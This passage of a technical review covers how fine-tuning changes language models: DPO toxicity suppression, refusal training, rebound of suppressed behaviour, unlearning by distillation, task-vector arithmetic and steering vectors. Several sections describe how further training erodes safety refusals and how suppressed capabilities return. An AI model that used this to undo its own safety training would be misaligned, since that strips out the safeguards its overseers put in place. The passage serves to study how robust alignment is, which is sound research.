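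The four groups follow from how they were defined, since two yes-or-no properties always give four combinations. Together they cover every neuron whose activation shifted in the direction that should reduce toxicity. The experimenters selected the neurons by that direction, so patching them would be expected to lower toxicity. It is more informative that shifts in feed-forward activations are enough to produce an effect as large as DPO's. Yang and colleagues supported this with a separate test that used no information from the DPO-trained models. They changed the activations of 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent each, in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, though the output again matched the reference text somewhat less well.

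The reanalysis supports Lee and colleagues' finding that the weights barely move, since the value vectors in all four models kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their old versions. It also fits the view that the capability remains, which Yang and colleagues describe as "thinly masked". But it undermines the idea that DPO acts on a small set of toxic neurons. If there is a wrapper here, it involves half the neurons in the network, and deleting a handful would not remove it.

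Similar weights are also weak evidence that a capability is intact. These small changes more than halved the toxicity score, so changes of the same size could also have damaged the mechanism that produces toxic text. The interventions that reactivated the old vectors are better evidence.

### Tasks, concepts and refusals

Toxicity depends partly on vocabulary, whereas most safety training is about which requests a model should refuse. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied refusal in an artificial language. It starts from the premise that whether a request is unsafe depends on the task and the concept together. "Design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are harmless, but "design a bomb" is not.

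Each input in the artificial language contains two task tokens and a string of text tokens. A task token stands for a function that replaces every symbol of the vocabulary with another, and no two symbols share a replacement. The model has to apply both functions to the string in sequence. The strings come from a probabilistic grammar, and the experimenters divided the symbols at an intermediate level of that grammar into two classes, to represent harmless and dangerous concepts. Most tasks count as safe for strings of the harmless class and unsafe for strings of the dangerous class, so the model has to consider both the task and the concept to tell whether a request is safe.

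Training had three stages. A small transformer first learned the grammar and the functions, then learned to carry out instructions, and finally learned to output a special "null" token, the equivalent of a refusal, whenever a request was unsafe. For the last stage, Jain, Lubana and colleagues compared three methods. With ℓ for the loss on an answer, which is high when the model finds that answer improbable, the methods are:

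- Supervised safety fine-tuning minimises ℓ(preferred answer).
- Unlearning minimises ℓ(preferred answer) − γ ℓ(rejected answer), so it also pushes the rejected answer down.
- DPO pushes in both directions too, but measures each change against the model from the second stage.

All three methods caused the activations for safe and unsafe requests to form separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. The experimenters measured the separation by taking an input's distance to the average unsafe activation and subtracting its distance to the average safe one. The result should be positive for safe requests and negative for unsafe ones. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more widely than supervised training did.

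To find the cause, they examined the first feed-forward matrix, which holds the keys, in each of the last two of the model's six blocks. For an input a, safety training adds a term ΔWa to the output of the original matrix W. This term was close to zero for safe requests and much larger for unsafe ones. A few input directions accounted for most of it, so the change acts rather like a detector of unsafe requests. Its output also pointed mostly in directions that W itself cannot produce, which explains why the unsafe requests ended up in a cluster of their own. A key matrix usually has more outputs than inputs, which leaves many such directions free, so even a random change would partly fall into them. Stronger evidence comes from a model that received further ordinary instruction training, whose ΔW used these free directions far less.

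The experimenters also scaled the change, replacing ΔW with αΔW. As α rose from 0 to 1, the two clusters moved apart. Raising α above 1 made the model with supervised safety training refuse unsafe requests more reliably, without making it worse at carrying out safe ones.

This is closer to a wrapper than the toxicity results are. The old computation runs almost undisturbed on safe requests, and a small addition diverts it on unsafe ones. But the experimenters chose the last two blocks because the clusters were clearest there, so the analysis doesn't measure how much the earlier blocks contributed. The measurements also cover how the model separates unsafe requests from safe ones, not whether it still works out the forbidden answer before it outputs the null token, as the wrapper account requires.

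Jain, Lubana and colleagues compared the pre-trained and chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on 500 safe and unsafe instructions and found similar clusters. The chat versions had also been through other training, including instruction tuning, so this comparison doesn't show that safety training alone produced the clusters.

### Why a suppressed behaviour might return quickly

The argument that safety training leaves capabilities intact rests largely on how quickly suppressed behaviour returns under further training, as it did in the counting and TinyStories models. An intact capability would explain this speed, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

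The simplest alternative explanation is that reverse fine-tuning restores the old capability quickly because the weights are still close to their old values, even if the model no longer computes the old function. This is a known weakness of reverse fine-tuning as a test, and it is hard to dismiss here because DPO changes the weights very little.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a different one, which they call elasticity. It has two parts: models tend to keep their pre-training distribution (resistance), and the more deeply a model has been aligned, the faster it returns to that distribution when someone trains it in reverse (rebound). They derive this by treating a language model as a program that compresses its training data. Suppose that the pre-training set is k times as large as the alignment set. When a small amount of new data arrives,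 their theorem states that compression worsens at rates related by

rate for alignment data ≈ k × rate for pre-training data

with k far above 1. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

The theorem assumes that the model compresses all the data jointly, but a real model is trained on pre-training, alignment and later data in sequence. The theorem also covers only the probabilities the model assigns to text. Any network that compressed its data well would rebound in this way, whatever its circuits, so the rebound is not evidence that a particular capability stayed intact.

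### The rehearsal priming effect

The third explanation is that earlier training still affects the relative probabilities of different answers, even after the overall behaviour has returned to normal. As a result, a model adapts faster to data it was trained on in an earlier stage of fine-tuning. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) call this the rehearsal priming effect in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*.

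Their theory starts from an alignment score, the probability s that the model gives an answer of the desired kind. Take the simplest case, where every answer is a single token and training on one token has no side effects on others. Let q⁺ be the model's distribution over the desired answers, given that it produces one of them, and q⁻ the same for the undesired answers. If p is the distribution of answers in the training data and η is the learning rate, one training step changes the score by about

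Δs = η s(1 − s) [ (q⁺ − q⁻)·p − s Σ(q⁺)² + (1 − s) Σ(q⁻)² ]

The first term in the brackets, the driving force, is large when the training data resemble the model's own desired answers more than its undesired ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which lowers s when s is high and raises it when s is low. Both of these terms contain a sum of squares that grows as the model concentrates on fewer answers, so narrow training should be easier to reverse.

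A small example shows how priming works. Suppose two models both give a desired answer 10 per cent of the time and split their undesired answers evenly between two options. There are two desired answers, A and B, and the training data contain only A. The first model has never seen these data, and half of its desired answers are A. The second has seen them before, and 90 per cent of its desired answers are A. The term in brackets is 0.90 for the first model and about 1.27 for the second. Both models behave equally well at the start, but the first training step improves the second model's score about 40 per cent more.

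To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues trained models in three stages. One experiment used positive film reviews, then negative ones until the model's score for positive sentiment returned to its original level, then positive ones again. They varied the length of the first stage and started the third from checkpoints whose scores were within 0.005 of the original. They also ran the experiment with the positive and negative reviews swapped, and repeated it with safe answers and with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad advice leads a model to misbehave more broadly. In all four settings, a longer first stage made the third stage faster.

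Matching the scores ensures that no model had a head start in behaviour. The researchers also looked for the trace by measuring the average log-probability per token of the first-stage data at the matched checkpoints. In one run with positive reviews, it was −3.000 in the base model, −2.893 after a first stage of 128 steps and −2.874 after one of 1,024. For safe answers, the values were −1.376, −1.152 and −1.041. Huang and colleagues argue that elasticity alone can't explain why the trace depends on the length of earlier training, because it would pull every model equally towards the pre-training data.

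The gap between the base model and the others is harder to interpret because the second stage also consisted of film reviews, and practice with negative reviews may make positive ones more predictable too. Comparing models whose first stages differed in length gives better evidence, although the differences are small for reviews and the trend was noisy in the misalignment setting.

A separate experiment on the rebound force varied the refusals used in safety training, from one stock sentence to answers in ten different styles. The less varied the refusals, the faster the model lost its safe behaviour under later training, as the theory predicts. But the researchers didn't measure either force directly, and they describe their results as consistent with the theory. They tested only supervised fine-tuning.

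The mathematics also assumes that the way training on one example affects another stays roughly constant. Huang and colleagues expect this to hold during fine-tuning but not during pre-training, so their results cover only the return of behaviour that fine-tuning had taught. The wrapper account is mainly about capabilities from pre-training. The priming effect is a plausible explanation for the return of these capabilities too, but this still needs to be tested separately.

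### Same outputs, different starting weights

The most useful control compares models that behave alike but started from different weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. As a control, they trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the same outputs.

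All three models now responded to Korean like a model that had never seen it. The team then trained each of them on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights was about as slow as the English-only model. A second experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, showed the same pattern.

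The outputs matched before retraining, at least on the kinds of text the team checked, so a trace in the output probabilities on such text can't explain the difference in relearning speed. This counts against rehearsal priming in this case. Something in the original weights made relearning fast, and imitating the outputs alone didn't transfer it. To account for this, elasticity would have to be a claim about what pre-training leaves in the weights beyond the output distribution they produce.

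The control doesn't reveal whether that something is a working capability or only a favourable position from which to relearn one, because the formerly bilingual model may have had both. A second method from the same study has this limitation too. Lee, Foote and colleagues partly overwrote a model's weights with noise before training it to imitate its former self:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_old + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights it replaces. More damage made relearning harder but required more compute. Because noise both breaks old circuits and moves the weights away from their old position, this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

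Evidence from before any retraining can help, because a model can't relearn anything while its weights stay fixed. For example, even harmless further training can weaken the refusals that safety training produces. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined models weakened in this way by translating their intermediate activations into word scores. The scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and ended up higher. Patching activations between the weakened model and its safer predecessor showed that the final layer had the most influence on which kind of word scored higher. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

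That quick recovery would be ambiguous by itself, but the intermediate scores and the patching, which involved no training, together suggest that the model still recognised harmful requests and that the route from recognition to refusal had changed. Guo and colleagues also found that a fixed refusal-style prefix could halve the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. This is weaker evidence because a model with little safety training might also continue a refusal once it had begun.

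A fine-tuned model may relearn a capability quickly because the original circuit survived, or because its weights stayed close to ones that produce the capability. To tell which, experimenters could disable the circuit they believe survived in one copy of the model, disable an unrelated part of similar size in a second copy to control for general damage, and then retrain both. If both copies recovered equally fast, nearby weights would be enough to explain the speed. If only the copy without the suspected circuit slowed to the pace of a model that never had the capability, that circuit was probably responsible for the fast relearning.

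## The task vector account: weight differences that can be added and subtracted

According to the task vector account, fine-tuning moves a network's weights in a direction that developers can add, subtract or combine with others without further training.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, write the task vector of a task t as

τ_t = θ_t − θ₀

where θ₀ stands for the base weights and θ_t for the fine-tuned ones. To edit a model with weights θ, they compute

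θ_new = θ + λτ

The scaling factor λ sets how far the weights move, and is chosen by testing several values on held-out examples. Adding the task vector τ to the base model with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. The account becomes informative only when the same vector also works when subtracted or combined with other vectors.

### Negation, addition and analogy

Subtracting a task vector from the fine-tuned model would only restore the base model. Ilharco and colleagues subtract it from the base model instead:

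θ_new = θ₀ − λτ

Subtracting a task vector moves the base model's weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, so it can weaken behaviour that the base model already had. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. They then classified a thousand generated texts as toxic or not. As a control task, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

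| Edit to GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Adding a random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Training to raise the loss on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |

The random vector had no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the change, not only its size. Training the model to do badly on toxic comments also eliminated toxic output but destroyed the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

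The same method worked on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written descriptions. Ilharco and colleagues used eight tasks, including recognising traffic signs, handwritten digits and types of land in satellite photographs. In the largest model, subtracting a task's vector lowered average accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent. Accuracy on the control task, a general collection of photographs called ImageNet, fell from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent. A random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9 per cent. Any change of that size to the weights may therefore cause a similar small loss on ImageNet. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later uses of negation to reduce untruthful answers, social biases and hallucinations.

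Addition sums the vectors of several tasks:

θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

For pairs of the eight image tasks, the combined model reached on average 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the two separate fine-tuned models. With all eight vectors, the best combined model reached 91.2 per cent. Gains were much smaller for language models already fine-tuned for a task. Adding the most helpful vector from 427 public models raised average accuracy on four tasks from 78.1 to 78.6 per cent.

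An analogy has the form "A is to B as C is to D". It builds a vector for task D from the other three:

τ_D = τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

Suppose a developer has Amazon reviews without labels, and Yelp reviews labelled as positive or negative. The developer fine-tunes one model to classify the Yelp reviews and two more to predict the text of each collection, then computes

τ(Amazon, sentiment) = τ(Yelp, sentiment) + τ(Amazon, text) − τ(Yelp, text)

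With the language model T5-base, this raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.8 per cent, with training on Yelp alone, to 92.7 per cent, the largest gain in the experiment. Training on labelled Amazon reviews gave 93.2 per cent. With T5-large and the roles of the two sites reversed, the gain was 0.1 percentage points, though the model trained on Amazon alone had little room to improve. In a separate test with photographs and sketches, analogies raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average, about as much as a hundred labelled examples would have.

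### Why adding weights could add behaviours

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so adding two weight changes won't necessarily produce both of their effects. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors from different tasks are usually close to orthogonal (at right angles), and suggest that this limits interference. Related tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, gave more similar vectors. But near-orthogonality is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal.

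A more precise explanation starts from a first-order approximation. Let f(x; θ) be the output for input x. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast this output changes as each weight moves away from its base value. If the weights move by a small amount τ, multiplying each movement by its rate and adding up the results gives

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

For two task vectors with scaling factors α₁ and α₂, it follows that

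f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + α₁ τ₁ · ∇f(x; θ₀) + α₂ τ₂ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

In this approximation, the two effects add up. The approximation leaves out terms that depend on the curvature of f, including one proportional to α₁α₂ through which the two vectors interact. The functions the approximation can express form the network's tangent space at θ₀.

Even if the approximation were perfect, addition would work only if each vector had little effect on the other task's inputs. On a photograph of a car, the traffic-sign vector would contribute α₂ τ₂ · ∇f(x; θ₀), and if this term were large, it would disturb the classification of cars.

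Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement. Let D_t be the set of inputs for task t, and assume that the sets do not overlap. A network is weight-disentangled for these tasks if

f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_t τ_t) = g₀(x) + Σ g_t(x; α_t τ_t)

where g_t is zero for every input outside D_t, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the sets. On a car photograph, the model then behaves as if only the car vector had been added, and on an image from none of the tasks it behaves like the base model. The functions g_t don't have to be linear in the weights. The definition also says nothing about accuracy, so a disentangled model can still be bad at all its tasks.

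Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a model falls short of this ideal by counting how often adding a second task vector changes the predictions the model makes with the first alone. In CLIP, such changes were rare close to the base weights but became more common when the scaling factors exceeded 1.

### What linearity explains

To test whether linearity is responsible for task arithmetic, they took vectors from ordinary fine-tuning and applied them to the first-order approximation of CLIP. They also trained a second set of vectors on the approximation itself, which amounts to fine-tuning in the tangent space. The table gives the results for ViT-B/32, one of three CLIP models tested, averaged over the same eight image tasks. "Relative accuracy" compares the combined model's accuracy with that of the corresponding single-task models.

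| Vectors and network | Addition: accuracy (%) | Addition: relative accuracy (%) | Negation: target accuracy (%) | Negation: ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | – | 48.4 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary vectors, real network | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary vectors, linear approximation | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 | 60.3 |
| Tangent-space vectors, linear approximation | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 | 60.8 |

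(In the negation test, they chose the scaling factor that reduced target accuracy most while keeping 95 per cent of ImageNet accuracy. The small loss on ImageNet is therefore a condition of the test and not a finding.)

In the addition test, the linear approximation was 14.3 points less accurate than the ordinary fine-tuned network. The second and third rows would be nearly the same if ordinary fine-tuning had stayed within the linear range. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic in the real network also relies on its non-linear behaviour. However, the linear version kept more of its single-task accuracy when vectors were combined and forgot more of the negated task, which indicates that it was better disentangled.

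Tangent-space training keeps this advantage and recovers most of the lost single-task accuracy. Across the three CLIP models, adding task vectors gave up to 5.8 points higher accuracy than with ordinary fine-tuning, and subtracting them lowered accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten by up to 13.1 points more. The benefit was smaller for larger models.

The linear case also gives a clearer idea of what disentanglement requires. After tangent-space training on examples x₁, x₂ and so on, the output for a new input x changes by a weighted sum of terms

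∇f(x_i; θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

If the base model's gradients on satellite images are nearly orthogonal to its gradients on images of cars, training on satellite images will hardly change its outputs on cars. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a separation of this kind in CLIP. The functions the linear model used to learn satellite images were much more active on those images than on cars.

This separation seems to come from pre-training. When the addition experiment was repeated with random starting weights, a network of the same design as ViT-B/32 reached 48.5 per cent on single tasks, but only 5.5 per cent after the eight vectors were added, about what it scored before any training. Tangent-space vectors also failed, falling from 27.8 to 3.8 per cent. Effects add up exactly at any distance in a linear model, so this second failure can't be explained by the weights moving too far for a linear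 approximation to hold. The likelier explanation is that, without pre-training, each vector affected the inputs of all the other tasks.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proposes encouraging disentanglement during fine-tuning by training each layer's matrix of weight changes to be approximately orthogonal. It proves that this helps even when two tasks share features, but the proof assumes the linear approximation, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found inaccurate for ordinary fine-tuning.

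### Cross-task linearity

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked for linearity inside the network instead of at its output. Let h_ℓ(θ) be the activations at layer ℓ of a network with weights θ. For two models fine-tuned from the same base on different tasks, they found that

h_ℓ(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ α h_ℓ(θ₁) + (1 − α) h_ℓ(θ₂)

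for α between 0 and 1. In other words, mixing the weights approximately mixes the activations. They call this cross-task linearity, and they observed it in image classifiers and in T5.

Addition follows from the case α = ½. The weights θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂) lie halfway between θ₀ + 2λτ₁ and θ₀ + 2λτ₂, so the activations of the combined model should be close to the average of the other two. To check that such an average is useful, the researchers computed it at one layer and passed it through the remaining layers of the base model. The result handled both tasks, whereas activations from only one of the edited models handled only one. For negation, the base weights lie halfway between θ₀ + λτ and θ₀ − λτ, which gives

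h_ℓ(θ₀ − λτ) ≈ h_ℓ(θ₀) − [h_ℓ(θ₀ + λτ) − h_ℓ(θ₀)]

Subtracting weights thus becomes subtracting a shift in activations, though the shift may differ from input to input.

This seems to contradict the finding that linearity can't account for task arithmetic. If cross-task linearity held exactly between the base model and a fine-tuned one, activations would move along a straight line and the first-order approximation would predict them perfectly. The two findings are compatible only because cross-task linearity is approximate. Zhou, Chen and colleagues make this point themselves, and they show that the deviation grows with the curvature of the network's output and the squared distance between the two models' weights:

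deviation ≤ ½ α(1 − α) · curvature · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² + higher-order terms

In these experiments, longer pre-training strengthened cross-task linearity, and so did fine-tuning data that resembled the pre-training data. The similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

They present cross-task linearity as a relaxed form of weight disentanglement and derive a formula in which each task vector contributes a separate term. But a task's term doesn't have to be zero on other tasks' inputs, so the derivation explains why the vectors' effects add up, but not why one task's vector doesn't interfere with other tasks.

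### How the tasks relate

Whether they do depends on the tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove conditions for success in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task has a characteristic pattern, a vector μ of length 1. An input contains some tokens equal to μ, some equal to −μ and some irrelevant ones, and the label depends on which of the first two is more common. For two tasks, the number

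α = μ₁ · μ₂

is positive if the tasks are aligned, zero if they are unrelated and negative if they contradict each other. The edited model is θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂.

Adding the second task works if α ≥ 0 and λ is at least 1 − α + β, where β is a small constant, so λ can be smaller when the tasks overlap more. No λ was found that gives a small error on both tasks if they contradict each other. Removing the second task while keeping the first works for unrelated tasks with λ ≤ 0, and for contradictory tasks with a negative λ in a limited range. For aligned tasks, this works only if the overlap is small enough. In all these cases |λ| must not be too large, because the error on the first task can grow in proportion to it.

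The third result covers new tasks, which are the target of task analogies. Suppose the existing tasks have orthogonal patterns μ_i, and the new task's pattern is Σ γ_i μ_i plus a part unrelated to any of them. A combination Σ λ_i τ_i solves the new task if Σ λ_i γ_i and Σ λ_i γ_i² both exceed 1 by some margin and no single λ_i is too large, so at least one old task must be relevant to the new one.

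Li and colleagues checked the first two results by training image models to tell odd digits from even ones. In task 1, 95 per cent of odd digits were red and 95 per cent of even digits were green. Task 2 had three versions. Colour was uninformative in the unrelated version, matched task 1 for 90 per cent of digits in the aligned version, and was reversed for 95 per cent of them in the contradictory version. The table shows the best result for each goal.

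| Relation of tasks | Goal | Best λ | Task 1 accuracy (%) | Task 2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Learn both | 1.4 | 91.8 | 88.4 |
| Unrelated | Remove task 2 | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | Learn both | 0.2 | 95.6 | 92.5 |
| Aligned | Remove task 2 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | Learn both | 0.6 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| Contradictory | Remove task 2 | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

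The pattern agrees with the theorems, but it doesn't show that the models in the "remove" rows have lost the ability to read digits. Their scores almost exactly match those of a classifier that looked only at colour, which would get 95 per cent on task 1 and 50, 90 or 5 per cent on the three versions of task 2. A model that could still read digits but answered by colour would get the same scores.

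Li and colleagues ran a test closer to practice, on a language model. They trained Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter novel. The overlap between the model's text and the original fell by 37 per cent for that novel and, as predicted for a related task, by nearly as much (35 per cent) for the second. It fell by 15 per cent for *Pride and Prejudice*.

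The proofs by Li and colleagues start from random weights, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that adding task vectors fails in real networks that start this way. The results are compatible because Li and colleagues build the separation of tasks into the data by giving unrelated tasks orthogonal patterns. In a real network, pre-training presumably has to create a comparable separation from images or text.

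### Task vectors as accumulated gradients

Another line of work asks what a task vector consists of. Gradient descent lowers the loss L_t on a task by repeatedly moving the weights against its gradient, at a learning rate η. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, consider the case where each step uses the whole dataset. After one pass through the data, the task vector is then

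τ_t = −η ∇L_t(θ₀)

Adding the vectors of several tasks with scaling factor α gives

θ₀ + α Σ τ_t = θ₀ − αη Σ ∇L_t(θ₀)

which is also the result of one step of joint training on all the tasks with learning rate αη. On this view, as *Model Merging* (2026) puts it, the scaling factor acts as an effective learning rate. This would help explain why results are sensitive to it, since a learning rate that is too high makes training overshoot.

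The exact result follows almost directly from the definition of gradient descent, because one pass over the whole dataset at once is a single step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on small batches. For longer training, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues prove that adding separately trained vectors differs from joint training by a term proportional to the square of the learning rate, η², and to the curvature of the losses. They bound this term only for simple feed-forward networks, and the theory does not strictly cover the Adam optimizer.

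Their experiments on seven image tasks suggest that the idea remains useful beyond the first pass. The first pass accounted for the largest share of the total gradient, and the gradients of the first five passes pointed in similar directions (their cosine similarity to the first was above 0.8). Combining models after a single pass worked about as well as combining fully trained ones. Ilharco and colleagues had already found that a task vector settles into its final direction early, and that the accuracy of a combined model stops improving after a few hundred steps.

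### When merging fails

Merging combines models fine-tuned for different tasks by adding or averaging their weight changes. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged sets of eight models with several methods, including task arithmetic, and found that losses varied widely between tasks. When they averaged eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, the merged model kept about 98 per cent of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on two language tasks but lost 28 per cent on recognising duplicate questions. On WNLI, a test with two possible answers, accuracy fell from 78.9 to 19.7 per cent. In two-thirds of 25 further groups of eight, accuracy on at least one task fell by more than 30 per cent.

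Forgetting alone doesn't seem to explain some of these failures. A model that had forgotten WNLI would get about half the answers right by guessing, so a score of 19.7 per cent suggests that the merged model was systematically choosing the wrong answer. On the duplicate-question task, all five methods scored exactly 63.2 per cent, which would happen if every merged model gave the same answer to nearly every pair.

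In a statistical test by Cao and colleagues, the task had a clear effect on whether merging failed (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), but the method did not (p = 0.58). Their conclusion that failure depends on the tasks and not on the method is too strong, because one method, DARE, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to zero on two tasks where plain averaging lost under 5 per cent.

For 28 pairs of models, they also computed four measures of conflict between the task vectors, such as how often their entries had opposite signs and how similar their directions were. More surprisingly, none of the four correlated significantly with the loss from merging. The distance between the two models' internal activations on the same inputs did correlate significantly with that loss, for every merging method except DARE. The reason may be geometric. If two models' activations are a distance Δ apart, the merged model's activations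 must be at least Δ/2 away from those of one of them, whatever method produced it.

This counts against near-orthogonality as an explanation of successful addition. Two orthogonal weight changes can still alter the same activations, and comparing only the weight changes would miss that. The evidence for activation distance also has a weakness, because WNLI, which was in seven of the 28 pairs, was an outlier in both its distance from the other tasks and its losses. In one of the other groups, replacing the worst task with more compatible ones reduced the largest loss from 71 per cent to 18 or 19, although dropping the worst task would probably have helped anyway.

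Other studies point to different causes. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found that merging does less damage to tasks the base model already performed well. This makes sense if merging weakens each vector, since a task the base model can nearly do depends little on its vector. The same study found that updates which merge well do so with any partner. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), by contrast, rejects a single score for all partners and examines how the predictors of success vary with the partner and the merging method. It also cites evidence that training a specialist for too long makes it harder to merge, which fits the gradient view.

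Ilharco and colleagues combined only models fine-tuned from the same base. Task arithmetic adds weights position by position, so each position must play the same role in every model. Two networks trained from different random starting points may compute similar functions with their neurons in a different order, and adding their weight changes would then mix unrelated parts. Researchers have had some success merging such networks after matching up their neurons.

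Even with a shared base, the need to choose a scaling factor is a practical limit. The best factor differs between tasks and combinations, and finding it requires held-out data. Ilharco and colleagues also found that higher learning rates during fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of combined models faster than that of individual ones. They suspect this is one reason vectors from public language models gave such variable results.

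### What a reusable weight difference explains

A task vector that works in several combinations is modular, meaning that its effect on one task persists when the weights are also changed for other tasks. Modularity is a substantive finding about the network because it fails when the starting weights are random and for some sets of tasks. It doesn't show what computation the vector adds or removes.

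In the GPT-2 experiment, subtracting the toxic vector might have damaged the neurons that promote toxic words, kept those neurons from activating, or strengthened something that outweighs them. Each would lower the share of toxic texts and leave perplexity almost unchanged. Telling them apart would require the methods used to test the wrapper account, such as patching activations between the edited and original models or retraining the edited model to see how fast toxicity returns.

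The modularity is also limited. Weight disentanglement is defined for tasks whose inputs don't overlap, so it doesn't cover an input that requires two tasks at once, such as a mathematics problem in a language added by a separate vector. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gains from many merging methods shrink considerably or disappear on tests that require new combinations of abilities. If each vector contributed a self-contained function that the rest of the network could use, such combinations should be easier.

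Li and colleagues worked out what a task vector does in their one-layer model. Fine-tuning makes the tokens that carry the task's pattern attend mostly to one another, and it turns a fixed share of the feed-forward neurons towards μ or −μ. They established this by analysing how training changes each weight matrix, and could not have inferred it from the edited models' accuracies alone.

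## Fine-tuning as a fixed shift in a model's activations

A task vector records how each weight changed, but it doesn't show what the changes do while the model runs. They may simply add the same vector, called an activation shift or steering vector, to the residual stream whatever the input. The toxicity experiment by Lee and colleagues suggested this, since preference training moved GPT-2's residual stream by a fairly consistent offset.

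In general, a change in weights has a different effect on each input. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, fine-tuning adds ΔWx to the output. Writing x̄ for the average input gives

ΔWx = ΔWx̄ + ΔW(x − x̄)

The first term is the same for every input, and the second varies. Fine-tuning acts like an activation shift if the constant term is enough to produce the new behaviour. Experimenters can test this by adding a fixed vector to the original model's activations and checking whether the behaviour appears.

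### Out-of-context reasoning

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on the language model Gemma 3 12B. In out-of-context reasoning, a model learns something its fine-tuning data imply but never state, and uses it to answer quite different questions. In one task, every training example offers two options and the model learns to choose the riskier one, although no example labels an option as risky. When later asked about itself, the model identifies itself as a risk-taker.

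The experimenters trained rank-64 updates on the feed-forward layers, either throughout the network or in a single layer. For the risk task, updating layer 22 alone worked as well as updating every layer. They recorded the vector that the layer-22 update added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarities between these 40 vectors almost always had an absolute value close to 1. Nearly all the vectors therefore lay close to one line, even though a rank-64 update can produce vectors in up to 64 independent directions.

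This comparison leaves out the length and sign of the vectors, so the update might still have added different amounts at different tokens. To test whether a constant amount would suffice, Wang and colleagues replaced the update with the average of the vectors, scaled to the update's average strength. In a task where the model learns the function 3x + 2 from example inputs and outputs, the averaged vector also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably than the update. For a model trained to choose the safe option, the words closest to the averaged vector included "lowering" and "cautious", but also "clarinet". The vectors for other tasks had no recognisable meaning.

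They also froze the model and trained only a single vector. This did at least as well as the low-rank updates on the risk task and two others. Their explanation is that the original model already represents a concept such as risk and many of its circuits use that representation, so pushing the activations towards it affects both the choices the model was trained to make and its answers about itself.

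Training often found a direction other than the concept's own. In some tasks a codename stands for something real, such as "City 12345" for London. The obvious vector for such a task is the model's activation for "London" minus its activation for the codename. This vector worked in early layers, but the trained vectors hardly resembled it. Runs with different random seeds also produced different vectors, so several directions can evidently produce the same behaviour.

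In the codename tasks, the experimenters added the fixed vector only at the codename's tokens, so its position depended on the input. Low-rank updates to all layers also produced almost no out-of-context reasoning on these tasks. The results are therefore stronger evidence about what a restricted update can learn than about ordinary fine-tuning.

### Conditional behaviour from a fixed vector

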